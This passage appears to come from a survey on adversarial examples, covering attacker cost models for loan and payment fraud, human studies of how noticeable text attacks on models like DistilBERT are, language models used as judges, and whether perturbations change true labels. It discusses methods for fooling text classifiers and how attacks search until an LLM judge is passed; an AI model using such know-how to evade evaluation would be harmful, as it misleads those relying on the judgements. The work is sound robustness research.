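where $p$ is the probability that a reviewer stops the attack and $L$ is any further loss if she does, such as a blocked account.

Suppose the fraudster in the 15-dollar fraud loses only the payment if a reviewer catches him. Each attempt costs so little that he still makes an average profit of 5 cents by changing the device, even if she catches 99% of attempts. If each detection also costs him an account worth 60 dollars, the attack stops being profitable once she catches about 20%.

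The fraudster's best choice also depends on the size of the payment. Suppose $L$ is zero and the reviewer catches 5% of device changes but never notices the change in account age. The fraudster should then choose the imperceptible change only if the payment exceeds about 500 dollars, because the older account costs an extra 24.90 dollars, roughly 5% of that amount.

### Does cost replace imperceptibility?

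Mathematically, an imperceptibility constraint is a special case of a cost constraint. If $c$ is the plain or weighted $\ell_p$ distance between two records, the cost-bounded attacker is the ordinary attacker with a distance limit. If $L$ is extremely large, even a small risk of detection makes an attack unprofitable, so the attacker must behave almost as if imperceptibility were a strict requirement.

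This works only if someone estimates $p$ and $L$, and Kireev and colleagues didn't do so in their main experiments. They counted the full amount as the attacker's gain, which assumes that no reviewer would ever stop an attack. That assumption may be reasonable for small card payments, which a bank may well approve automatically, but it is doubtful for home loans, where an officer would presumably want proof of a claimed degree before lending hundreds of thousands of dollars.

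The loan attacks could still be profitable with a reviewer in place. If she stopped nine out of ten attempts to obtain a 500,000-dollar loan, the average gain would still be 50,000 dollars per attempt. Deterring the attacker would require a penalty beyond losing the loan, such as prosecution, so $L$ matters at least as much as $p$.

These numbers are hard for a defender to estimate. Kireev and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because their defence depends on guessing the attacker's costs, budget and gains correctly. They reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on the costs, because a model that resists an attacker with low costs will also resist one with higher costs. But without information about reviewers, the safe lower bound on the risk of detection is zero. A cautious bank would then train its model against attacks that its own staff would catch, and might lose accuracy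 for no benefit.

Distance limits have the same problem when researchers don't say who the reviewer is. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people can tell two inputs apart depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look. A clerk with ten seconds per application and an auditor with an afternoon would need different values of $\epsilon$, so a single value labelled "imperceptible" can't be right for both.

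### Partial adoption since 2025

Recent work on text has adopted parts of this view. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses four of Chen and colleagues' five security tasks, leaving out misinformation. Its attack never queries the target model, which fits their advice to keep queries few. But the paper still scores the altered texts on similarity to the original, fluency and grammatical errors, two of which Chen and colleagues treat as secondary. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) comes closer to their position, requiring only that rewrites preserve the goal of the attack.

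Other researchers still require imperceptibility. Raina and Gales wrote in 2023, a year after Chen and colleagues' paper, that adversarial attacks must be imperceptible. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark for defences, uses their notation and calls the distance limit $\epsilon$ the "maximum imperceptibility threshold".

For tables, *CaFA* (2025) uses distance as a stand-in for effort, which is close to the cost view, but it assigns no prices and has no term for the gain. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (2026) limits distance and likelihood, so it treats two equally plausible changes of the same size as equally available to the attacker, even if one costs 10 cents and the other 10,000 dollars.

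## What people notice when they are tested

Checking altered texts with software instead of people makes sense only if the software's results match readers' judgments. Researchers who introduce a new attack have often reported small tests in which readers seemed satisfied. Two studies that tested other researchers' attacks on readers had much less favourable results.

### Tests by the makers of attacks

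*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, used two human judges for each task. They rated grammar, classified the texts and said whether each altered sentence was similar to its original. Panels this small were normal. Dyrmishi and colleagues looked at 15 papers on attacks and found that three had no human evaluation. Only six had people check both the label and some aspect of naturalness, and five of those six used fewer than ten people.

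A larger sample doesn't help if the task doesn't measure whether people notice the changes. *T3* (2019) recruited 533 crowd workers and concluded that people notice its altered texts much less than models do, but the workers chose which texts were better written, classified reviews and answered questions. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers gave altered texts the correct label 77% of the time on one dataset and 84% on another, which the paper took as a sign that most were "humanly imperceptible". But a reader can spot a clumsy substitution and still label the text correctly.

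Results like these also need a baseline, because people make mistakes on unaltered texts too. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), judges correctly classified 91% of altered examples from MNLI, a dataset for entailment. In *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), trained crowd workers averaged only 80.4% on unaltered examples from the same dataset. The judges in the first study were presumably more careful or had easier examples, so they could still have scored several points higher on unaltered texts than on altered ones.

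*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) did include a baseline. Its workers were only 2% less accurate on altered film reviews than on the originals. The reviews came from IMDB and are an easier test than short reviews, because a reader confused by a few odd words can rely on the rest of a long text.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The 2023 survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues used reviews of at most 50 words from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. They ran nine word-level attacks against DistilBERT, a small language model, and drew about 3,000 altered reviews from the 25,283 that fooled it. They recruited 378 participants, 178 through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and 200 through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Of these participants, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, and 59 had only limited working proficiency.

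In the first part of the questionnaire, the single-view test, participants who thought a computer had altered a review also marked the words they suspected. In the second part, participants saw four more altered reviews, were told how many words the attack had replaced in each, and had to pick exactly that many. The third part, the side-by-side test, used the same four reviews.

Participants' sentiment labels matched the dataset's for 71.86% of the altered reviews. The paper's introduction says that people would put the other 28.14% of adversarial examples in a different class from the original. This overstates the effect of the attacks, because participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the unaltered reviews. Ambiguous reviews, wrong dataset labels and careless participants cause some disagreement even without an attack. The perturbations can account for only the difference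 of 16.9 percentage points.

That gap is the better measure of how much the attacks changed people's answers, but it doesn't give the number of damaged reviews, because the survey can't distinguish reviews whose sentiment was reversed from reviews that were too garbled to judge. If an attack either left a review's sentiment alone or clearly reversed it, and readers made mistakes at the same rate in both cases, about 22% of the reviews would have to be reversed to produce the gap, since some readers of a reversed review would give the original label by accident. If the attack instead garbled reviews so badly that readers had to guess, about 44% would have to be garbled.

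### Measuring suspicion with d′

Participants judged 60.33% of the altered reviews, and 21.43% of the originals, to have been altered by a computer. The first figure means little without the second, because someone who calls every text altered will catch every attack without being able to tell altered texts from originals.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a person's ability from their readiness to say yes. It assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of oddness. Altered texts seem odder on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader says "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

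$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the hit rate, the share of altered texts that the reader calls altered. $F$ is the false alarm rate, the share of originals that the reader calls altered. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people can't detect the alterations at all, the hit rate equals the false alarm rate and d′ is zero.

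Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report d′, but their pooled rates are enough to calculate it:

$$d' = z(0.6033) - z(0.2143) = 0.26 - (-0.79) \approx 1.05$$

A trusting reader who flags 30% of altered texts and 6% of originals has almost the same d′ as a wary one who flags 80% and 42%. Under the theory's assumptions, a reader with a d′ of 1.05 who was shown one altered review and one unrelated original would pick out the altered one about 77% of the time. So people detect these perturbations well above chance, but far from reliably. Pooling people with different thresholds usually lowers d′ a little, so a typical participant may have done slightly better than the pooled figure suggests.

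The next table gives the results by attack. The d′ values are calculated as before, using the 21.43% false alarm rate for every attack. The last column gives participants' average answer, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), when they saw both versions and said whether the meaning was the same.

| Attack | Correct label | Judged altered | d′ | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 0.81 | 1.70 |
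| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 0.94 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.27 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 1.19 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 0.70 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 1.08 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 1.15 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 1.02 | 2.58 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | | |

BAE and CLARE use a language model to choose words that fit the sentence. Their reviews aroused less suspicion than most, but participants labelled the sentiment only slightly better than chance. TextFooler's reviews kept their sentiment much better but looked more suspicious. BAE would therefore rank above TextFooler in an evaluation that tested only suspicion, and below it in one that tested only labels. FGA did well on both measures, but FGA and IGA are limited to replacing 20% of the words, while the survey included reviews from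 the other attacks with up to 40% replaced.

The survey deliberately covered a wide range of perturbation sizes. More than a quarter of the answers in the first part were about reviews with 35% to 40% of their words altered, or up to 20 words in a 50-word review. Participants were more suspicious of heavily altered reviews, so an attack that replaces only one or two words would probably have a lower d′. But the number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether people gave the correct label, so limiting word changes may help hide an attack without doing much to preserve the label.

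### Which words, and why

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people can detect 45.28% of the altered words. But participants marked words only in reviews they had judged to be altered. Counting the other reviews as zero lowers the share to roughly 27%. The measure also doesn't penalize marking unaltered words, so a participant who marked the whole review would be credited with finding every altered word.

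The second part avoids both problems because participants had to choose a fixed number of words in every review. They found 52.38% of the altered words. The attacks had replaced between a fifth and a quarter of the words on average, so someone choosing at random would have found about that share of the altered words. Participants did more than twice as well as chance, but they knew that every review in this part had been altered.

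Participants seem to suspect most of these texts because their meaning is unclear. They rated the clarity of altered reviews at 2.60 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.44 for originals. They suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. They also suspected 21.43% of the originals, so a perturbation that leaves a review easy to understand may arouse almost no extra suspicion.

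The results on grammar are more confusing. LanguageTool, the proofreading program that some attacks use as a filter, found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews. When participants saw both versions, they said the attack had added errors to 40.6%. People may call a word ungrammatical when it's only odd, but even so, LanguageTool is a poor substitute for human judges because it flags fewer than half as many texts as they do.

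Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that perceived grammar errors don't make a text more suspicious, because participants suspected 44.6% of the reviews in the "yes" column for errors and 73.0% of those in the "no" column. However, the question was whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" should mean no errors. The results for the nine attacks also suggest that the columns are reversed. When people saw only the altered version, CLARE had the highest reported share of texts with errors (53.8%) and BERT-Attack had the lowest (23.7%). When people saw both versions, CLARE had the lowest share of texts with added errors (16.4%) and BERT-Attack had the highest (55.4%). Across all nine attacks, the two measures have a correlation of about −0.91, which would be very strange if both measured errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues probably reversed the answers to the question about grammar rules,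 in which case bad grammar does arouse suspicion.

The finding on language skills has a similar problem. Participants with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of altered reviews, compared with 57.0% for native speakers, and the paper calls this higher accuracy. But it doesn't give a false alarm rate for each group, so participants with professional proficiency may have been more likely to suspect any text, altered or not.

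The participants all knew that a computer had altered some of the reviews. An ordinary reader isn't looking for alterations and would probably notice fewer. Altered texts are also much rarer in practice than in the survey, where they made up half of the first part. If one review in 100 were altered, a moderator with the survey's hit and false alarm rates would flag about 22 of every 100 reviews, and about 97% of the flagged reviews would be unaltered.

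### An earlier test with nearly the same result

In 2020, Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and another synonym attack, GeneticAttack, with crowd workers. They mixed real and altered film reviews of about 20 words, asked whether each was real or computer-altered, and collected ten answers per review. Workers were right 69.2% of the time. They flagged 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the real ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.07. This is close to the 1.08 for TextFooler in the 2023 survey, which used different readers and texts.

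Workers saw the original and altered texts with the differing characters highlighted, then rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues considered an average of at least 4 necessary. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

They worded this question carefully because many earlier studies had asked only how similar the two texts were. People tend to call two sentences similar if most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. This may help explain why *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* and *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* reported similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1. Even with the clearer question, on average only about half of the ten workers chose the same answer, so readers often disagree about whether an edit preserves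 the meaning.

TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with stricter limits, raised the average rating for short reviews from 3.37 to 4.18, though it fooled the model far less often. Workers' accuracy at spotting altered reviews fell to 58.8%, which corresponds to a d′ of at least 0.44, so the perturbations were harder to notice but not imperceptible. Software can get closer to human judgement if researchers ask people first and set its thresholds from their answers.

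### What the annotators rejected in Adversarial GLUE

Wang and colleagues had people screen altered texts for a benchmark. Their paper is now a standard source for the claim that about 90% of adversarial texts either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators, but that figure includes texts that no annotator saw. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) is one of the papers that repeat the claim.

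Software first removed texts that fooled one model but not two others, and those with more than 15% of their words altered. Five annotators then labelled each remaining text, which was kept only if at least four of them gave it the original label. The table below shows the results for the five word-level attacks, averaged for each task. Its last column is calculated from the filter rates in the paper.

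| Task | Removed by software | Left for annotators | Share of those that annotators rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 81% | 19% | 71% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 77% | 23% | 58% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 82% | 18% | 70% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 85% | 15% | 68% |

Most of the 90% therefore comes from the software filters. A text's failure to fool a second model does not show whether its meaning changed. Annotators rejected 53% to 71% of the texts they saw, more often because they disagreed with each other than because they agreed on a different label.

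Some unaltered texts would fail the same test. Individual annotators were right about 89.2% of unaltered film reviews and 80.4% of unaltered MNLI examples. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% of the reviews and 25% of the MNLI examples would get fewer than four correct answers out of five. Altered texts failed much more often, so the attacks caused many of those failures.

The first filter, which kept only texts that changed the answers of three models, may have made the damage look worse. If an edit changes the right answer, every good model should change its answer too, so the filter favours texts whose original label is no longer correct.

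Texts with visible edits can often pass this kind of screening. Annotators rejected 63% of the film reviews they saw from TextFooler, but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which mostly adds typing errors such as "fo01ish". Wang and colleagues kept such texts on purpose because their benchmark requires the label to stay the same, and they didn't ask annotators whether anything looked altered.

### Human studies since 2025

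Readers may react differently to attacks that use a language model to write the altered text. In *Q-FAKER*, people rated the altered texts as slightly more natural than the originals (4.11 vs. 3.93 out of 5 on one dataset and 3.87 vs. 3.64 on another). They gave the altered texts about 3.8 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. If ratings like these hold up in larger tests, readers will no longer spot such attacks because the text seems suspicious, and the main question will be whether the text still means the same thing.

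*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) tested indirectly whether altered statements kept their meaning. It showed 244 people a summary of an event and asked how realistic a statement was, given that summary. People rated altered statements as realistic as the originals, and the paper took this as evidence that their meaning hadn't changed much. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* asked 349 people a similar question. An altered statement can pass this test even if it changes a detail that the summary leaves out, so the test is better at catching large changes of meaning than small ones.

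*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested more directly how noticeable edits to characters, words and whole sentences are in research papers, using 31 master's and PhD students who knew the field. Such students are sensible observers for academic papers, but the sample is less than a tenth of the size of the 2023 survey's.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now have a language model judge altered texts instead of a person. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang, 2023) gave language models the same instructions and questions as human experts to evaluate stories and adversarial texts. The models also gave higher ratings to the texts that the experts rated higher. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check whether altered texts keep their label and read fluently, and calls this a more accurate and objective way to evaluate them.

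The best recent evidence for this practice comes from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Two people and a language model judged whether the original and altered versions of 150 examples meant the same thing. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the kappa between the two people was 0.63. On these examples, the model could have replaced either person without lowering the agreement. But with only two annotators, the comparison depends heavily on who they were.

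Results from other fields are less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language models judged legal analyses, and their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The models agreed with each other much more than the human annotators did, which could easily be mistaken for accuracy. The low correlations are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the annotators barely agreed on comprehensiveness scores, and even a perfect judge can't closely match a very noisy average.

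Attacks create a further problem because they search for texts that pass the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial tests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance at identifying whether an attack had produced harmful output, although such judges usually agree well with people on ordinary test sets. Judging harmfulness isn't the same as judging meaning, but a similar failure is likely wherever an attack keeps trying texts until one passes. Similarity scores have this weakness too. In InCrediblAE, a shared competition on adversarial texts, automatic measures of meaning matched human judgement poorly, so *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) had people compare pairs of altered texts instead.

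These studies test judgements of meaning, quality or harm. A language model that makes those judgements well may still predict poorly what people notice, since it can detect a Cyrillic letter swapped for a Latin one that no reader would see.

### The missing experiment on tables

A search of arXiv found no study that showed people altered tables and tested whether they noticed anything. It returned a study of images and two papers that didn't test observers, He and colleagues' comparison of attacks and Ballet and colleagues' paper on a weighted norm. The search didn't cover the wider web or PubMed, a database of medical research, so it could have missed a test with doctors and patient records. Some researchers have asked people to answer questions from edited tables, but that tests whether the answer is still clear, not whether people notice the edits.

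*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed 330 people an original image and a heavily altered one, then asked them whether each of 50 images was altered. The images had perturbations of several sizes, so the researchers could relate $\epsilon$ to what people detect. A modified version of this experiment could use loan records to relate each competing definition of imperceptibility to what people detect.

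The observers should be working loan officers, since few other people know what a normal application looks like. Comparing them with people who have no lending experience would show how much that knowledge matters.

Each officer would see one application at a time, laid out as a bank would present it. She would decide whether to approve it, say whether somebody had altered it, and mark any columns she suspected. As in the 2023 survey, no officer would see two versions of the same record. If each column stayed hidden until the officer clicked on it, the experiment would also record which columns she checked, and researchers could compare her clicks with the weights that Ballet and colleagues derived from correlations.

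A shorter part would follow, in which officers compare two records side by side. Any officer can find a changed cell this way, so the study should ask whether the difference would matter to her decision. Some pairs should be identical, because people sometimes report differences that aren't there. The evaluation of the geometry-inspired attack used this control for text.

Unaltered applications would give the false alarm rate. The experiment should also include applications with ordinary clerical mistakes, since an officer may notice a wrong total and assume the applicant added badly. A separate group of officers should only make lending decisions and hear nothing about tampering until the end. Their results would better reflect everyday work, where nobody has warned the officer that half of the applications are false.

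The altered records could come from five kinds of attack, one for each definition of imperceptibility: attacks that keep distance small, change few columns, avoid columns that experts check, satisfy mined rules, or keep records likely under a learned model. Sixty officers could each judge 60 applications, 30 unaltered and six from each kind of attack, giving 360 judgements for each definition and 1,800 for the unaltered records. If answers from the same officer are modestly correlated (0.1), this is enough to estimate d′ for each definition to within about 0.2. That is precise enough to distinguish an attack that officers detect as well as readers detect TextFooler from one that they can't detect at all. At two minutes per application, each officer would need two hours.

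Entity tables would be cheaper to test because the observers needn't be professionals. Researchers could show football fans and people who don't follow football a column of players, either alone or next to the players' clubs. If the column is shown alone, an observer who knows neither name should find it nearly impossible to detect that a golfer has replaced a footballer. A football fan would probably notice if the clubs were visible. The difference in d′ between the two displays would measure how much the same-class condition depends on hiding the rest of the row.

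## Who decides whether the true label has changed

Even if nobody notices an edit, the result isn't an adversarial example when the edit has also changed the right answer. Checking this requires a source of right answers other than the model. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such a source an oracle. It can be a human decision-maker or the unknown rule that connects inputs to their labels. If the model $f$ classifies the original $x$ correctly and $O$ is the oracle, $x^{\text{adv}}$ is an adversarial example only if

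$$O(x^{\text{adv}}) = O(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x^{\text{adv}}) \neq f(x)$$

Attack success rates usually test only the second condition. For example, He et al. count an attack as a success whenever the model's answer differs from the original record's label, even if the edit has made the new answer correct.

Some inputs have no correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) lets the oracle assign these to a "garbage class", which for handwritten digits would include a meaningless scribble. The 18-year-old in the age group "Greater than 45" also belongs in this class. Because no such person can exist, a model's prediction about whether he will reoffend can't be right or wrong.

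### Where the right answer comes from

| Task | Oracle | What the oracle needs | Can an edit to the input change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | A reader | The text | Yes, if the text now expresses another opinion |
| Type of a column | A list of classes | The names in the column | Yes, if a new name belongs to another class |
| Loan default | Whether the borrower repays | The borrower, months or years later | Not by itself |
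| Diabetes | A laboratory test | A blood sample | Not by itself |

The label is a property of the input in the first two tasks, but in the last two it is a property of a person, whom the record only describes.

Jacobsen et al. and Tramèr et al. both define the oracle as a function that gives each input one label. That works for a digit or a review, but of two loan applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other default. For a given record, we can only ask what share of applicants repay. If an edit to the record lowers that share from 90% to 60%, repayment is still the more likely outcome, but a bank could reasonably refuse applicants with the edited record.

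Researchers also can't use later events to label the records that an attack on a dataset creates, because those records describe people who don't exist and will never repay or default. Researchers can show an altered review to readers, but for an altered loan application they usually assume that the original label still holds.

Readers are also an imperfect oracle, since they sometimes disagree with the dataset's label even on unaltered reviews. Digits are much easier to label. When Tramèr and colleagues showed people 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label to 98.

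### Two diabetes patients

The two patients whose records LowProFool changed so heavily did not have diabetes. He et al. also attacked the records with DeepFool and C&W, and logistic regression's prediction changed to "diabetes" each time. The first patient's value comes first in each pair.

| Record | Glucose (mg/dL) | Body mass index | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 / 74 | 30.2 / 29.7 | 24 / 23 |
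| C&W | 136.0 / 136.9 | 43.2 / 46.0 | 24.3 / 23.2 |
| DeepFool | 159.5 / 191.9 | 49.0 / 59.9 | 32.7 / 36.9 |
| LowProFool | 199 / 199 | 67.1 / 67.1 | 41.7 / 41.7 |

They use these cases to test feasibility. According to the clinical ranges they collected, a glucose reading below 140 two hours into a tolerance test is normal, 140 to 199 indicates impaired tolerance, and 200 or more indicates diabetes. They conclude that the attacks often push glucose and body mass index into "infeasible ranges". That description fits a body mass index of 67.1, or the insulin level of 2.65 that LowProFool gave the second patient, which is well below the reference range's minimum of 16. But a glucose reading of 159.5 is feasible, and is what one would expect from a less healthy patient.

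Whether the model made a mistake depends on the oracle. If the oracle is the 200 threshold, the model was wrong all six times, because LowProFool stopped one unit below it. But the dataset's labels can't come from that threshold. LowProFool seems to have stopped at the highest reading in the data, so a threshold of 200 would label no patients diabetic, yet the dataset labels some as diabetic. The 1988 paper that introduced the data used it to forecast the onset of diabetes, so the label probably records a later diagnosis.

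A doctor who read the LowProFool records would see a severely obese patient of about 42 whose glucose is just below the diabetic range, and would hardly find a prediction of diabetes unreasonable. The prediction is easier to call an error for the C&W records, since glucose is still in the normal range and age has barely changed. But a body mass index above 40 means severe obesity, so a doctor would still expect a higher risk than before the perturbation.

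If the oracle is a later blood test, whether the true label has changed depends on how the numbers changed. If somebody tampered with the file of a 24-year-old whose glucose is really 86, her health is the same as before, and the model is wrong to predict diabetes. If the altered numbers are accurate, they belong to a different patient, for whom "diabetes" may well be correct. The experiment doesn't specify which case it represents, and the success rate is the same for both.

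I think the second reading fits these cases better. The attacks succeeded largely by raising glucose and body mass index, which made the patient look sicker, so the prediction should have changed. A prediction that changed because of a medically irrelevant column would be much clearer evidence of a flaw in the model.

### A small, consistent change that flips the label

The diabetes attacks made large changes and ignored how the columns relate, but those faults didn't cause the mistaken labels. This is clear from a synthetic dataset that Zhou and colleagues built to test LCSA, their attack that adjusts related columns together. They wrote the dataset's labelling rule themselves, so anyone can calculate the true label of an altered record.

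In this dataset, which they call the chain, each column depends on earlier ones. Without the random noise, the equations are

$$x_2 = 2x_1, \qquad x_3 = x_2 + 0.5x_1, \qquad x_4 = \tanh(x_3)$$

and the true label is 1 if $x_3 + \ln(x_2 + 1) \leq 1$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an attacker raises $x_1$ from 0.2 to 0.25 and updates the other columns to match.

| Record | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_3 + \ln(x_2+1)$ | True label |
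|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.836 | 1 |
| Altered | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.555 | 1.030 | 0 |

Both records satisfy every equation exactly, so the altered one is no less plausible than the original. The $\ell_2$ distance between them is 0.19, or about 0.10 if each column is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The main experiments allowed distances of up to 0.5 on the scaled columns. A model that changes its answer from 1 to 0 here is correct, but the evaluation would count the change as a successful attack.

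The true label changes where $x_1$ is about 0.242. Without noise, roughly 30% of the records are close enough to cross that point within the distance limit while still obeying every equation. LCSA left the classifier with 13.9% accuracy on this dataset, so changed labels could explain a substantial part of its success, though probably not most of it. Zhou and colleagues could have applied their own rule to the altered records, but for the chain they report only the model's accuracy and how far the records deviate from the equations.

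A better measure of distance wouldn't solve this in general. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any input, everything with the same label is closer than anything with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Someone who had one could classify any new input by finding the nearest of a set of labelled examples, one from each class. The proof covers any measure of similarity, so it applies to the encoders that compare texts as well as to $\ell_p$ norms.

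The proof still allows a safe budget for a particular record, because any perturbation smaller than the distance to the nearest label change preserves the label. But in the chain, a single $\epsilon$ can't suit the whole dataset. A record with $x_1 = 0.24$ is so close to the boundary that almost any budget is too large, while one with $x_1 = 1.5$ could change a great deal and keep its label.

### False reports and real changes

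A loan record can change because somebody misreports an applicant's circumstances or because those circumstances really change. Suppose a bank has correctly refused an applicant who would have defaulted. She then does one of three things, and the model approves her.

| What she does | Is the new record true? | Would she now repay? | Is the approval right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges a payslip | No | No | No |
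| Pays to share an account with someone who has excellent credit | Yes | No | No |
| Finds a better-paid job | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The second row is Kireev and colleagues' example of buying a better credit score. The score really is higher, but the borrower is no more likely to repay. The first two rows therefore satisfy the oracle condition, although only the first involves a lie. The third row is an honest improvement, and a bank that trained its model to resist it would refuse people who now deserve a loan.

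A definition of imperceptibility based only on the record can't distinguish the first row from the third. A forged salary of €45,000 and an earned one produce the same numbers, the same distance from the original and the same plausibility. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a bank statement.

Using the loan officer as the oracle creates the same difficulty. Given only the application, she too would accept the forged salary and approve the loan. Her decision would change the true label from "refuse" to "grant", so the forgery would no longer count as an adversarial example, even though it is the fraud that Ballet and colleagues' threat model describes. Repayment is therefore the better oracle for loan fraud, although it is much harder to observe.

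### Explanations that look like attacks

Banks sometimes have a good reason to look for changes that would reverse a decision. A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what small change to her record would have led to approval, such as €4,000 more income. A typical search takes the form

$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{grant}$$

where $d$ is a distance. This is essentially Szegedy and colleagues' original search for adversarial examples.

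Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, describe counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent, and derive upper limits on how much the results can differ. At least one attack on credit scorecards, which He and colleagues mention in their review, uses a method from counterfactual explanations.

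If an explanation and an attack come from the same calculation, something else has to explain why one seems helpful and the other harmful. Browne and Swift attribute the difference to semantics, or what the changed quantities mean. An applicant can understand "€4,000 more income" but not a faint pattern of pixels. This distinction works less well for tables, where an attack changes the same meaningful columns as an explanation does.

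Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ formally in their relationship to the true label and their tolerance of distance. The first property is more useful for loans. The model must get an adversarial example wrong, whereas a counterfactual explanation only has to describe accurately what the model would do, whether or not that would be right. The tolerance of distance differs because an applicant wants the easiest route to approval, while an attacker may accept a much larger change if it works.

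The same search result can therefore serve as an explanation and as an adversarial example. Suppose the smallest change that reverses a refusal is having two pets instead of none. This accurately explains the refusal and exposes a flaw in the model. If the applicant lists two imaginary pets on her next application, the change becomes an adversarial example. If the search instead returns a higher income and she earns it, she has made an honest improvement.

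### When the model should have changed its answer

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer when the true label has changed:

$$O(x^*) \neq O(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x^*) = f(x)$$

Jacobsen and colleagues introduced this in 2018 as excessive invariance. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from its internal code to an image. They combined the part of one image's code that determines the answer with the rest of another image's code, then converted the result back into an image. The new image looked like the second one, but the classifier gave it scores identical to the first image's for all 1,000 classes.

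The same mistake can count as either failure, depending on which record was perturbed. Suppose a model approves an applicant whose true label is "refuse". If the original record was a similar applicant whom the model rightly refused, the model changed its answer when it should have kept it. If the original was an applicant whom it rightly approved, the mistake was failing to change the answer. Attack success rates for tables and text normally cover only the first case.

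That omission can make a useless model look secure. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that no perturbation can change the output of a model that always gives the same answer. About 88% of records in the chain dataset have the true label 0, so a model that always answered 0 would keep 88% accuracy under every attack and seem far more robust than the classifier that LCSA attacked.

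Tramèr and colleagues tested whether training against small perturbations pushes real models in this direction. They altered handwritten digits to resemble other digits, keeping the changes within the size that robust models are supposed to withstand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Attacks that changed about 26 pixels per image succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4, an automated method succeeded on 37% of digits, and a researcher editing by hand succeeded on 88%.

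An undefended network agreed with the new label on 51% of the digits that people relabelled under the 0.4 limit. Five robust models agreed on only 8% to 27% of them, although three of these models were not designed for perturbations of this kind or size. Another model has a proof of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label for 96% of the automated examples, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original labels still apply.

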